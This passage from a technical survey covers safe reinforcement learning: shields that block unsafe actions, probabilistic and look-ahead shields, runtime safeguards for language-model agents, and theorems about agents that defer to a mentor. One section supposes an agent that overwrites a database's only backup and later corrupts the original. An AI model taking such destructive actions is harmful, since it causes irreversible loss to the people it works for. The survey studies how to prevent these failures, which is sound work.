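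The overflow is non-local because of the holding time. If the agent could close the valve after one second, it could safely open it at any level up to 97 litres, and one second of look-ahead would be enough. With a holding time of n seconds, the highest safe level for opening the valve is 99 − 2n litres, or 79 litres for a holding time of ten seconds.

The same reasoning applies at the bottom of the tank, where a closed valve may let the level fall by three litres before it can open again. The agent may therefore close the valve only at 4 litres or more. Which actions are safe depends on the valve's position and how long ago it moved, as well as the level, so the shield has to track all three. At 95 litres, for example, a valve that has been open for three seconds is safe because the agent can close it at once, but a closed valve must stay closed. The game for this small example has 602 states.

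### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put a shield. A pre-emptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose first and replaces the action only if it is unsafe, so it can be added to an already trained agent without changing the agent. The agent can also rank several actions, and the post-posed shield then takes the highest-ranked safe one.

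When the shield replaces an action, the designer must decide what the agent should learn from it. The designer can penalize the proposed action, so the agent learns to avoid it without ever carrying it out. Alternatively, the designer can credit the proposed action with the reward that the replacement earned, but then the agent has no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions. Under either scheme, the final policy may still contain unsafe actions, so the designer has to leave the shield in place after training.

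In the experiments of Alshiekh and colleagues, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones and often learned faster. One agent learned to drive a simulated car around a block. The car moved 3 pixels per step and could turn by up to 7.5 degrees, so a car heading straight for a wall needed twelve steps and 20 to 25 pixels to turn parallel to it. Crashing into a wall was therefore a non-local catastrophe. The shield's only input was which side of the car had a wall less than 60 pixels away, and the shield took two seconds to compute. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

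In Seaquest, an Atari game about a submarine, the shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out. The agent saw only the screen, but the shield read the depth and the oxygen reserve directly from the game's simulator. The agent scored about as well as before and never broke the rule. A real submarine would need reliable instruments to measure its depth and oxygen.

### What the proof covers

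Alshiekh and colleagues prove that, as long as the environment stays within the abstraction, no agent behind the shield can break the rule. The shield also always leaves the agent at least one action. Both guarantees hold from the first step of training and for any learning algorithm, but they require that the game can be won from the starting state.

The shield also provably interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far, taking that action would leave a chance of a violation no matter what the agent did next. The real environment may be safer than that one, so a blocked action may be harmless.

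The shield's guarantee holds only if the abstraction is correct. Suppose a faulty valve lets in 3 litres per second instead of 2. The shield still permits the agent to open it at 93 litres, and three seconds later the tank has taken in 9 litres and overflowed. The construction counts this case as a win for the agent's side, since the shield has to work only in environments that match the abstraction. Alshiekh and colleagues call the corresponding game state a "paradise state", because the agent's side wins from there whatever happens. Once the environment has visibly contradicted the model, the shield therefore permits every action. A designer who wanted caution in that situation would have to add it separately, for example with an alarm or a fallback policy.

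An abstraction that is merely too coarse leaves the agent safe but restricts it more. If the designer knew only that the inflow was at most 5 litres per second, the shield would let the agent open the valve only at 84 litres or below. If the inflow could reach 33 litres per second, no shield would exist, because opening the valve at 1 litre could overflow the tank within three seconds and leaving it closed could let the tank run dry.

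The remaining difficulty is that the game can become too large to solve. It has up to one state for every combination of a state of the abstraction and a state of the rule, so it grows quickly as the abstraction becomes more detailed. Alshiekh and colleagues reduce the problem by modelling only what matters for safety. The water-tank shield needs the water level and the valve's recent history, but not the energy use, which the agent has to learn. This works when danger depends on a few variables, but when it depends on most of the environment, as losing a point in Pong does, the abstraction has to be nearly as detailed as the environment itself.

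### When the designer accepts some risk

Like the backward recursion, the classical shield of Alshiekh and colleagues treats any chance of a violation as unsafe, so in a random environment it can leave the agent with almost no allowed actions. Jansen and colleagues therefore proposed probabilistic shields in 2020. These calculate each action's risk, which is the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes the action and then follows the safest possible policy. The shield blocks the action if this risk exceeds a limit, which is a fixed number in some versions and a multiple of the lowest risk available in that state in others.

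Limiting the risk of each action does not necessarily limit the risk of a whole run. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a three-step environment. In each of the first two steps, the agent can choose a careful action with no immediate danger or a bold one with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Its only action in the third step also carries a 10 percent chance. An agent that is careful twice runs a total risk of 10 percent, and one that is bold twice runs a risk of 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1 percent.

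Suppose the shield permits any action with a risk of at most 0.2. At the first step, the bold action has a risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, assuming that the agent will be careful at the second step, so the shield permits it. At the second step, the bold action again has a risk of 0.19, and the shield permits it again. Both checks were correct, but the agent has run a total risk of 0.271, because each check assumes careful behaviour afterwards and nothing enforces it.

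Heck and colleagues prove that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can both keep the total risk within the limit and never interfere with a policy that already does so. The classical shield does both when the limit is zero. Their example amounts to a coin toss, after which the agent can either act safely or choose an action that is certain to cause a catastrophe. The risk limit is 50 percent. A policy that chooses the catastrophic action after only one of the two outcomes is within the limit, but a policy that chooses it after both is certain to end in catastrophe. When the agent proposes the catastrophic action after heads, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done after tails. If the shield permits the action after both outcomes, the total risk can reach 100 percent, and if it blocks the action after either one,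 it interferes with a policy that met the limit.

No shield can both limit total risk and avoid interfering with any acceptable policy, so Heck and colleagues keep the limit and let the shield interfere with some acceptable policies. Their shield starts by permitting only the safest actions. It then considers, one at a time, choices that the agent has proposed, and permits a choice only if the worst policy the shield would then allow still meets the limit. The order matters because a useless choice added early can use up some of the allowed risk and leave too little for a useful one.

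The shield can also grow while the agent is running, but only between episodes. In the coin-toss example, a shield that updated immediately would permit the catastrophic action after heads in one run and after tails in another, so the total risk would again be 100 percent.

Heck and colleagues tested several shields on small tasks, with agents that ignored safety, preferred safe choices or acted at random. The table gives the probability of catastrophe for the agents that ignored safety and, in brackets, the share of proposed actions that each shield allowed. The shield with a limit on each action allows a fixed increase in risk over the safest action.

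| Task | Limit on total risk | No shield | Classical shield | Limit on each action | Whole-run shield, updated between episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management | 0.05 | 0.479 | 0.000 (77%) | 0.479 (100%) | 0.047 (84%) |
| Drone delivery | 0.20 | 0.240 | 0.000 (21%) | 0.240 (100%) | 0.160 (54%) |
| Slippery corridor | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.000 (2%) | 0.000 (2%) | 0.100 (20%) |

In the first two tasks, the limit on each action had no effect. In the corridor, it was as restrictive as the classical shield. The whole-run shield met the limit in all three tasks and was less restrictive than the classical shield. It used more memory, though never more than 500 megabytes, and still answered at least 700 queries per second. Heck and colleagues assume that the designer knows every transition probability, and their largest environment had about 87,000 states.

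### Looking a fixed number of steps ahead

A shield can search forward from the current state for a fixed number of steps and block actions that lead to a violation within those steps, which avoids having to solve the whole game in advance. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021) calls this approach *bounded prescience* and applies it to agents that have already learned to play. With a five-step search and no further training, agents trained by two different algorithms satisfied all the safety properties that the paper classes as shallow, in 30 test runs per property.

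The number of action sequences to search grows exponentially with depth. An Atari controller has up to 18 actions, so five steps allow up to 1.9 million sequences, and 300 steps allow a number with 377 digits. Enforcing one property in Bowling would require searching hundreds of frames ahead, as would preventing many of the lost points in Pong. This kind of search therefore handles local catastrophes, and non-local ones that the agent can still avert a few steps beforehand. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) tries to look further ahead by searching in a learned model and estimating the dangers beyond the search depth.

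In a small environment, a computer can look much further ahead. It first calculates the lowest risk for one step from every state, then uses those results to calculate the risk for two steps, and so on, so the work grows in proportion to the number of steps. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test how look-ahead affects safety in environments of up to 2,000 states. The shield permits an action if the estimated risk within the look-ahead distance is at most 5 percent.

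The "crossroads" environment is designed to illustrate deferred risk. The agent chooses between two roads and follows its choice for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other gives more reward but can end in an unsafe state. In another environment, "gravity", the agent collects rewards near a gravity well that may drag it in. The table shows how the final policies performed, averaged over 100 training runs.

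| Look-ahead (steps) | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Crossroads: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 25 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 21.5% | 22.16 |
| 50 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 13.2% | 19.36 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 1.5% | 1.24 |

At the crossroads, the decisive error comes at the first step. Shields that looked 6 and 75 steps ahead gave identical results, and both were as unsafe as no shield. The danger disappeared only when the look-ahead covered the whole road. A designer who tested depths of 6, 12, 25, 50 and 75 would have seen no improvement and might have concluded that look-ahead was useless here.

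In the gravity environment, by contrast, each increase in look-ahead reduced both the danger and the reward. In a third environment, where an aircraft must avoid another plane that changes altitude at random, about 8 percent of episodes were unsafe at every look-ahead depth. Episodes in this environment last only 20 steps, so looking further ahead than that could not help.

### Unknown probabilities

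The shields described so far require the designer to know the chance of each transition or, for a classical shield, at least which transitions are possible. Unknown chances can be estimated from data, but a shield that treats the estimates as true may permit a dangerous action if an estimate is slightly too low. For each transition, *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates a range that very probably contains the true chance, and the shield assumes the worst values within those ranges. For example, an action with an estimated risk of 10 to 30 percent would fail a 20 percent limit because the shield would assume a risk of 30 percent.

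Their shield also limits the risk of a whole run by giving the agent a budget, which starts at the risk that the designer accepts. Before acting, the agent must divide its budget among the action's possible results so that the expected budget afterwards, in the worst case, is no greater than the current one. A catastrophe uses up a budget of 1, and every other state needs at least the risk that the agent cannot avoid from there.

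This solves the three-step problem of Heck and colleagues. Suppose the agent starts with a budget of 0.2 and takes the bold action. The 10 percent chance of catastrophe uses 0.1, which leaves a budget of (0.2 − 0.1) / 0.9, or about 0.11, if the agent survives. A second bold action would need a budget of 0.19, so the shield blocks it. If the agent is careful at the first step, it still has 0.2 at the second and can take the bold action then. In either case the total risk is 19 percent.

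Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if every range contains the true value, every policy the shield allows meets the limit in the real environment. In their experiments, the overall confidence that the ranges were correct was 95 percent, so there was up to a 5 percent chance that some range missed the true value and the guarantee did not hold. Each individual range needs much higher confidence, because all of them must be correct together. An environment with 1,000 states and 4 actions has up to 4 million possible transitions, so the chance of error for each can be only about one in 80 million.

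Data also cannot prove that a transition is impossible, because one that has not occurred in 10,000 trials may just be rare. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the designer knows which transitions are possible or that every possible transition has at least some known minimum probability. Either assumption is difficult to justify for a poorly understood environment, and a shield that relies on it might miss a rare route to catastrophe.

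They tested the method on media streaming, a grid world with bombs and a version of Pac-Man, using a simulator to take between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state. A shield based on single estimates often broke the safety limit with small or moderate numbers of samples. The interval-based shield met the limit but earned less reward at first, and with too few samples the method could not construct it. Each setting had only three training runs, and each evaluation had 15 test episodes. This is enough to reveal frequent failures but not to verify a small failure rate, for which the proof is better evidence.

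### Learning the model while exploring

Brorholt and colleagues consider an agent that has to gather the data during its own training because it has no simulator that can start from any state. They assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The agent counts the outcomes of each action. After every 1,000 training episodes, a program uses the counts to update the estimated probability ranges and compute a new shield.

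At the beginning the ranges are wide, and a shield that uses the worst case classifies almost every action as too dangerous. In that case it permits only the actions whose estimated risk is within one percentage point of the lowest available. The shield can block an action simply because too little is known about it, but the agent cannot learn more without taking it. The shield cannot distinguish an unfamiliar action from one that the data have shown to be dangerous.

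Brorholt and colleagues avoid this circularity by letting the agent bypass the shield in 5 percent of its steps and choose at random from all actions, including those the shield would block. When they restricted these random choices to permitted actions, the agent tended to stop exploring once it had found one acceptable route, and in two of the five environments it missed better ones. The bypass makes the method unsuitable for catastrophes that must not happen even once, because an unshielded action can lead the agent into an irrecoverable state.

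The learned shield still prevented many failures. In the gravity environment, the final policy of an agent without a shield was unsafe in 99.2 percent of episodes. With the learned shield and a look-ahead of 100 steps, the figure was about 4 percent. With a shield computed from the true probabilities, it was 4.5 percent, but the agent earned a reward of 19.86, compared with 8.27 with the learned shield. This difference is roughly how much reward the agent lost by not knowing the probabilities.

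Assuming the worst values within the estimated ranges did not always produce the safest policy. In the aircraft environment, the agent found a mediocre route early and used it often, which narrowed the ranges along it. Other routes looked riskier only because the agent had less data on them, so the shield kept it on the mediocre one. When the shield assumed the best values instead, the agent could try other routes and learned a safer policy.

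### Shields over longer manoeuvres

Another way to look further ahead is to evaluate whole manoeuvres instead of single actions. Researchers call such a manoeuvre an option. It has its own policy and its own condition for ending, such as "drive to the next intersection". Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, train an estimator, which they call a safety critic, to predict the probability that the agent will complete an option without a violation. The designer supplies rules that give the safety of each single step, and the critic learns the rest from experience, using the equation

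P(safe | s, o) = E[ P(safe | s, a) · (β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) · P(safe | s′, o)) ].

Here o is the option, a is the action it takes in state s, s′ is the next state and β(s′) is the probability that the option ends there. If the option ends, the equation counts only the safety of the current step. If it continues, the equation multiplies this safety value by the probability that the remaining steps are safe.

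The test was a simulated city in which the agent had to reach a goal without hitting pedestrians. On one map the vehicle had inertia, so it had a 30 percent chance of repeating its previous movement instead of following the new command. A shield that checks only the neighbouring cells intervenes too late on this map. If the agent is moving towards a pedestrian in the next cell and commands a stop, it still has a 30 percent chance of hitting them. From two cells away the chance is 9 percent, and from three cells away it is 2.7 percent.

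On this map, agents with option-level shields committed 75 percent fewer violations during training than agents with one-step shields when the critic learned alongside the policy, and 98 percent fewer when the critic was trained beforehand. The 75 percent figure is more relevant to safe exploration, because training a critic beforehand requires experience that some agent has already collected. The tests used noise-free sensors, and the designers supplied the four options, one for each direction.

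The method multiplies the probability of choosing each option by its estimated safety and rescales the results, which makes dangerous options less likely but does not block them. If an agent is equally inclined towards two options with estimated safety of 0.9 and 0.1, it will choose the dangerous one 10 percent of the time. The critic also estimates safety only until the option ends, so an option that ends safely at an intersection from which every road leads to disaster would receive a high score. Longer options would reduce this problem but give the agent fewer opportunities to react.

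### The work of writing a model

Shields are little used in reinforcement learning research outside the groups that develop them. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this partly to a lack of convenient software. They had earlier developed Tempest, to their knowledge the only available tool that computes shields for environments that involve chance. Their new TempestPy connects it to Gymnasium, a standard programming interface for reinforcement learning. In their example, a few lines of code produce a shield that looks 15 steps ahead and permits actions with a risk of at most 5 percent. If no action meets the limit, the shield permits the least risky ones. Because the limit applies to each action, Heck and colleagues' objection about whole runs applies here too.

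The user must still describe the environment in PRISM, a specialised language for probabilistic models, and write a function that translates the agent's observations into states of that model. A mistake in this function can be as dangerous as one in the model, because the shield would then apply its rule to the wrong state. Tempest can also replace chance with an opponent who always chooses the worst result, so the user does not need exact probabilities, but the shield becomes more restrictive. Pranger and Könighofer provide software that writes the PRISM model automatically for a collection of small grid worlds. This is possible because each grid world, unlike a road or a power grid, is defined by a program that contains all of its rules.

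### Runtime checks for language-model agents

Language-model agents run commands and use other software, and a safeguard can check their actions at runtime too. AgentSpec applies rules to single actions, whereas Pro2Guard (2025) estimates the risk that an agent will reach an unsafe state. A rule against deleting files outside a project folder, for example, prevents a local catastrophe. But the rules might permit an agent to overwrite the only backup of a database, and an hour later the agent might run an update that corrupts the original. To prevent that loss, a safeguard would have to intervene before the agent overwrites the backup, which requires some estimate of what is likely to follow.

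Nobody can write down all the states and transitions for an agent with access to a computer and the internet, so a shield's risk estimate has to come from a simplified model. If the model describes how the agent usually behaves, the estimate accounts for the agent's later mistakes, unlike a calculation based on the safest possible policy. But the model then describes only the agent that produced the data, so the estimate can be wrong for a new version of the agent or an unfamiliar task.

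## What can be proved about learners that have no model and may ask for help

A shield needs at least a rough model of the environment. Suppose an agent has no model and faces two doors that look alike. One leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the other to a room that gives no reward and has no exit. Any learning rule opens the left door first with some probability p. The agent therefore reaches the good room with probability p if it is on the left and 1 − p if it is on the right. These cannot both exceed one half, so for every rule there is an arrangement of the doors in which the agent reaches the good room with probability at most one half. Experience cannot help, because the agent learns which door is which only by going through one. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the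 "Heaven or Hell" problem. The catastrophe is local because the agent could avert it with its last action, but the agent cannot tell which action would do so.

### Regret and reversible mistakes

Theorists usually measure how well an agent learns by its regret, the best policy's expected total reward over T steps minus the agent's. They look for algorithms whose regret is sublinear, meaning it grows more slowly than T, so that the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. A regret of √T, for example, is 1,000 after a million steps, or 0.1 percent of the available reward if the maximum per step is 1. In the two-door example, every learning rule loses at least half of all future reward in one of the two arrangements. Its regret there is about T/2 or more, so no algorithm can achieve sublinear regret in both.

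Published guarantees avoid the problem by assuming that mistakes are reversible. Some assume an ergodic environment, in which the agent can always get back, and others return the agent to the start after each episode. A less obvious method measures regret against the best policy from the agent's current state. An agent in the worthless room then has no further regret, because no policy could do better there. A trap is a state that permanently lowers the reward the agent can get. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, points out that algorithms with sublinear regret by this measure eventually enter every trap they encounter, if they work in a broad enough class of environments.

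### Agents that have to try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that asymptotic optimality is dangerous, even though it is a very forgiving standard. An agent is asymptotically optimal if it eventually does as well as possible from the position it has reached, however badly it did before. The strong version requires the expected value of the agent's policy to converge to the best possible value with probability 1 in every environment that a computer program could generate. The weak version requires convergence only on average over time.

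The theorem assumes that the true environment has no "heaven", a course of action whose value approaches the maximum. Under this assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent or become inaccessible to it. An event is inaccessible if, after some point, the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to cause it with at least some fixed probability. The paper's title refers to one such event, the agent's destruction.

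The proof shows that such an agent must repeat every routine infinitely often, as long as the opportunity keeps recurring. Suppose one routine is driving towards a cliff for ten steps, and the agent stops after its third attempt. Some computable environment is identical to the true one until a fourth attempt, after which it gives the maximum reward forever. An agent that never makes the fourth attempt cannot distinguish the two environments, so it behaves identically in both and keeps receiving less than the maximum. That is not optimal in the second environment, which contradicts the agent's guarantee. If each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of destroying the agent, its probability of surviving is 37 percent over 1,000 attempts and about 1 in 22,000 over 10,000 attempts.

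One of the three recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful. An asymptotically optimal agent in his position would have to jump to find out.

The theorem is weaker than its title suggests, because a catastrophe can become inaccessible without the agent losing much. A fence in front of a cliff, for example, makes the fall inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues call inaccessibility "incapacitation" because they are thinking of advanced agents in the real world, which could hardly lose every means of destroying themselves without losing most of their other abilities. They concede that the word does not suit a chess program. The theorem also gives no date by which the destruction will happen.

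It applies to agents with a guarantee of optimality, and an agent without one can stop exploring. In an example from the same paper, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while a second action either never gives a reward or gives 1 from some unknown step onwards. The agent weighs these possibilities by their probability and discounts future reward by 10 percent per step. Trying the unknown action once at the start is worth 0.5875, more than the 0.5 from the safe action. If the unknown action still gives no reward at step 100, the probability that it never will has risen to 102/103, and another try is worth less than 0.46, so the agent may then stop trying it for good. Whether it stops in time to avoid a catastrophe depends on its initial probabilities, which someone has to supply.

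### Leaving the exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. It lets a mentor choose the action when it expects to learn enough, and otherwise takes the action it currently believes has the highest expected reward. They prove that the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero and that the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor would from the same position. In a 10-by-10 grid where each cell had a 20 percent chance of containing a permanent trap, the mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to it in about 7 percent of steps and earned more than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents.

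Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor, but the rest of its behaviour is not protected in this way. When it acts to earn reward rather than to learn, it may wrongly predict that an action is good and enter a trap. The guarantees that follow also apply to these actions.

### Taking only actions the advisor might take

In Kosoy's setting, the agent knows that it is in one of N possible environments, each with finitely many states and actions. It knows the rewards but not the transition probabilities. At each step it can act or delegate the decision to an advisor, and it sees what the advisor does. In every state, the advisor must never take an action that lowers the reward obtainable in the long run, and must take a best long-run action with a probability greater than some ε. The advisor must therefore avoid traps, but it can otherwise be far from optimal.

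The agent periodically picks one of the N environments at random, according to its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action in this state under every hypothesis it still considers possible. If not, it delegates to the advisor. In the example with two doors, one hypothesis puts the good room on the left and the other puts it on the right. Each door is one that the advisor would never open under one of the hypotheses, so the agent delegates. It learns which room is good from this one request, by watching which door the advisor goes through.

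The agent delegates only when its remaining hypotheses give different predictions about what the advisor might do, so each delegation provides information. With N equally likely hypotheses, the agent starts with ln N units of uncertainty. Each delegation removes at least a fixed minimum on average, which limits the expected number of delegations. The argument requires the agent to discard hypotheses once their probability falls below a threshold η. The agent may discard the true hypothesis, with a probability of up to about ηN, and it can then enter a trap.

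Kosoy measures time by the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. If the horizon grows by a factor of 10,000, the bound on the average loss per step falls by a factor of ten, and the bound on the number of delegations over the agent's whole life rises by a factor of ten. This is very little help for such a long period. But the bound on the loss grows at least as fast as N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses. With ten hypotheses, four actions and ε = 0.1, the bound is uninformative until the horizon exceeds about 32 million steps, even if the constant that the theorem leaves unspecified is only 1. The agent may do much better in practice than the theorem guarantees.

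A trap in this sense is a permanent loss of reward, and a catastrophe need not cause one. A car that hits a pedestrian and drives on may count as safe, as it may under Moldovan and Abbeel's criterion. The theorem would protect the pedestrian only if the designer ended all reward after a collision.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, drop the requirement of finitely many states. Their agent considers a possibly infinite list of world-models, in which the next observation may depend on everything that has happened so far. It keeps the most probable models, adding them in order until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 0.95. It then chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward across these models is highest. It consults a mentor if this worst-case expected reward is zero, or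 if the mentor would do better by more than a random margin under a randomly sampled pair of models, one of the world and one of the mentor.

If the list includes the true environment and the true mentor policy, the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. The safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened. With high probability, the agent will never be the first to cause E, although the mentor might. The theorem applies if a computer could recognise E from the agent's history and proposed action, within limits on time and memory that the designer sets when choosing the models, even if the designer never thought of E.

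The proof uses a model that is identical to the true world until E happens and pays no reward afterwards. Until E happens, no evidence can distinguish this model from the true world, so its probability relative to the true world does not change. If β is close enough to 1, the agent always keeps this model among those it considers. An action that would cause E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent prefers any action with a higher worst-case value and asks the mentor if there is none.

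The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w),

where w is the agent's initial probability for the true world and c is how likely the double was at the start relative to the true world. Suppose w is 0.001 and c is 0.1. To keep the risk below 1 percent, the designer then needs a β of at least 0.999999. At β = 0.95 the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter note that a period of actions by the mentor at the beginning could raise w considerably.

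The theorem applies to harmless novelties as well as disasters, so a very cautious agent also avoids useful things that nobody has done before. It can still improve on its mentor by choosing better among familiar actions. If one action gives a reward of 1, another gives 0.5, and the mentor picks between them with a fair coin, the agent learns to favour the first. The main limitation is that the computation is feasible only for very simple collections of models. The results also describe the limit of infinite time and give no bound on how long the agent needs the mentor.

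### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues replace beliefs about whole worlds with a measure of similarity between situations. In each of T rounds, the agent sees an input described by n numbers and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has a payoff, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in every round. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's, and the aim is for total regret, not just the average per round, to approach zero as T grows.

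The central assumption is local generalisation. If π(x) is the mentor's action for input x and μ(x, a) is the payoff of action a, there must be a constant L such that

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

Using the mentor's answer for a similar input x′ increases the risk by at most L times the distance between the inputs. With L = 0.5 and a distance of 0.02, the risk increases by at most 1 percentage point.

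This assumption is not sufficient. The paper proves that, in general, any agent whose requests become rare is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a range divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe, and the other carries a risk of catastrophe of at most 0.005 percent, which falls to zero at the section's edges. Which action is safe varies between sections without any pattern. An agent that makes 1,000 requests in a million rounds learns about at most a tenth of the sections and guesses in the others. It is wrong in about 450,000 rounds, at an average risk of 0.0025 percent each, so its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is roughly 0.001 percent.

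To rule this out, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn by ordinary online methods, so the mentor's answers on some inputs must constrain its answers on others. The main version also assumes that the inputs do not concentrate too heavily in any small region. Under these assumptions, both the total regret and the rate of requests approach zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. When the inputs have one dimension, the bound on regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/3), and the number of requests grows roughly as T^(5/6). Ignoring constants and logarithms, these rates give an added risk of 1 percent and one request every ten rounds when T is a million.

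The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and follows the policies in proportion to their weights. At random moments it asks the mentor what to do and reduces the weights of the policies that chose a different action. Before taking an action, it also asks if the current input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor recommended that action. The weights limit how often the agent acts differently from the mentor, and the distance check limits how much risk each difference can add. The proof multiplies these two limits.

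### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent that only avoids catastrophe might achieve nothing else. The earlier paper left open whether it could also earn high reward when some actions are irreversible, and Plaut and colleagues show in the later paper that it can. The agent and the mentor now start from the same state and act separately, and regret is the difference between their total rewards. If the mentor picks the good door and the agent picks the bad one, the agent's regret is nearly T. Local generalisation must now hold for the transition probabilities, meaning that the mentor's action in a similar state leads to a similar distribution of next states.

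The algorithm is essentially the same. The agent never sees payoffs, so its behaviour does not depend on them, and the earlier kind of bound therefore holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation. Some of these functions can treat a step into a worse part of the environment as the catastrophe. The proof then splits the regret into reward lost by being in worse states than the mentor and reward lost by acting worse in those states. Each move into worse states loses at most T steps of reward, but the total probability of such moves shrinks as T grows, so the expected loss from them grows more slowly than T.

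Regret and the number of requests for help both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. The table lists the resulting number of requests, ignoring constants and logarithms, so its figures show the trend and do not predict how a real system would behave.

| Dimensions n | Share of steps with a request, for a million steps | Number of steps for a share of 1 percent |
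|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

With more than a few dimensions, the agent makes so many requests for help that it is self-sufficient only in a mathematical sense, and human time is expensive. The number is high because the requests have to cover the whole space of situations. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could reduce it substantially. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it also requires a lot of computation over the class of policies. Their agent aims to match its mentor, whereas Kosoy's can approach the best possible reward even with a mediocre advisor, but only in a finite environment.

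### How the assumptions fare against non-local danger

These assumptions become demanding in the water tank example of Alshiekh and colleagues. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, so opening it at 94 litres makes an overflow unavoidable if inflow is at its fastest and there is no outflow. A payoff that counts only an overflow in the current second treats opening the valve as safe. The earlier paper's regret does not count the overflow either once it is unavoidable, because it compares the agent with a mentor in the same position. The bound covers this error only if the payoff function counts opening the valve as the catastrophe and satisfies local generalisation.

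The condition on L may not hold near the edge of the irrecoverable set. If the mentor opens the valve at every level below 94 litres, the answer for 93.99 litres is fatal at 94, and no finite L allows for such a jump over so short a distance. Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which the cancer risk of a spot on an X-ray rises abruptly above 3 millimetres. They answer that a good description of the situation would place the two cases far apart. For the tank, such a description would already have to reflect where the irrecoverable states begin, which the agent was not supposed to need to know.

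A cautious mentor can also solve this problem, because wide margins make the mentor's advice safer to generalise as well as to follow. If the mentor never opens the valve above 90 litres, the agent would have to apply an answer at least four litres away from the level it was given for to cause an overflow, so L = 0.25 per litre is enough.

The agent must also recognise that a situation is unfamiliar before it makes the decisive error, since asking for help after the valve has opened at 94 litres is too late. Its measure of distance between situations must therefore include everything that matters later, such as the valve's position and how long ago it moved. An agent that compared only water levels might apply advice meant for a different valve position without asking for help. The theorem assumes that the agent observes the full state and measures distances perfectly, and Plaut and colleagues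 acknowledge that reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs is a major unsolved problem.

Cohen and Hutter's theorem doesn't need a measure of similarity. Its event E can be the decisive action itself, so it covers catastrophes that nobody recognises until much later. But if that action is complicated to define, its double will usually be improbable, which makes c small and requires a β even closer to 1. The theorem also stops protecting against an event once it has happened, even if the mentor caused it by mistake.

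The mentors in these theorems all demonstrate actions, which requires less of them than blocking the agent's actions would. Cohen and Hutter observe that people may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster even though they would never carry it out themselves. A plant operator who always cuts the fuel early protects the turbine without knowing where its irrecoverable states begin, but an overseer who vetoes the agent's actions needs to know roughly where they begin. The operator's habits are less reliable when the agent asks for help in a situation that its own actions have created and that the operator has never experienced. If the mentor's habits lead to irrecoverable states, an agent that matches the mentor will reach them too. Plaut and colleagues therefore suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use such an agent.

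## Experiments with penalties and human overseers

The mentors in these theorems show the agent what to do. In most experiments with neural networks, the agent gets less help. Either it receives a penalty when something goes wrong, or a person watches it and stops actions that look dangerous. Using a penalty takes less work, because the designer only has to recognise a catastrophe after it has happened.

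### A penalty for coming close

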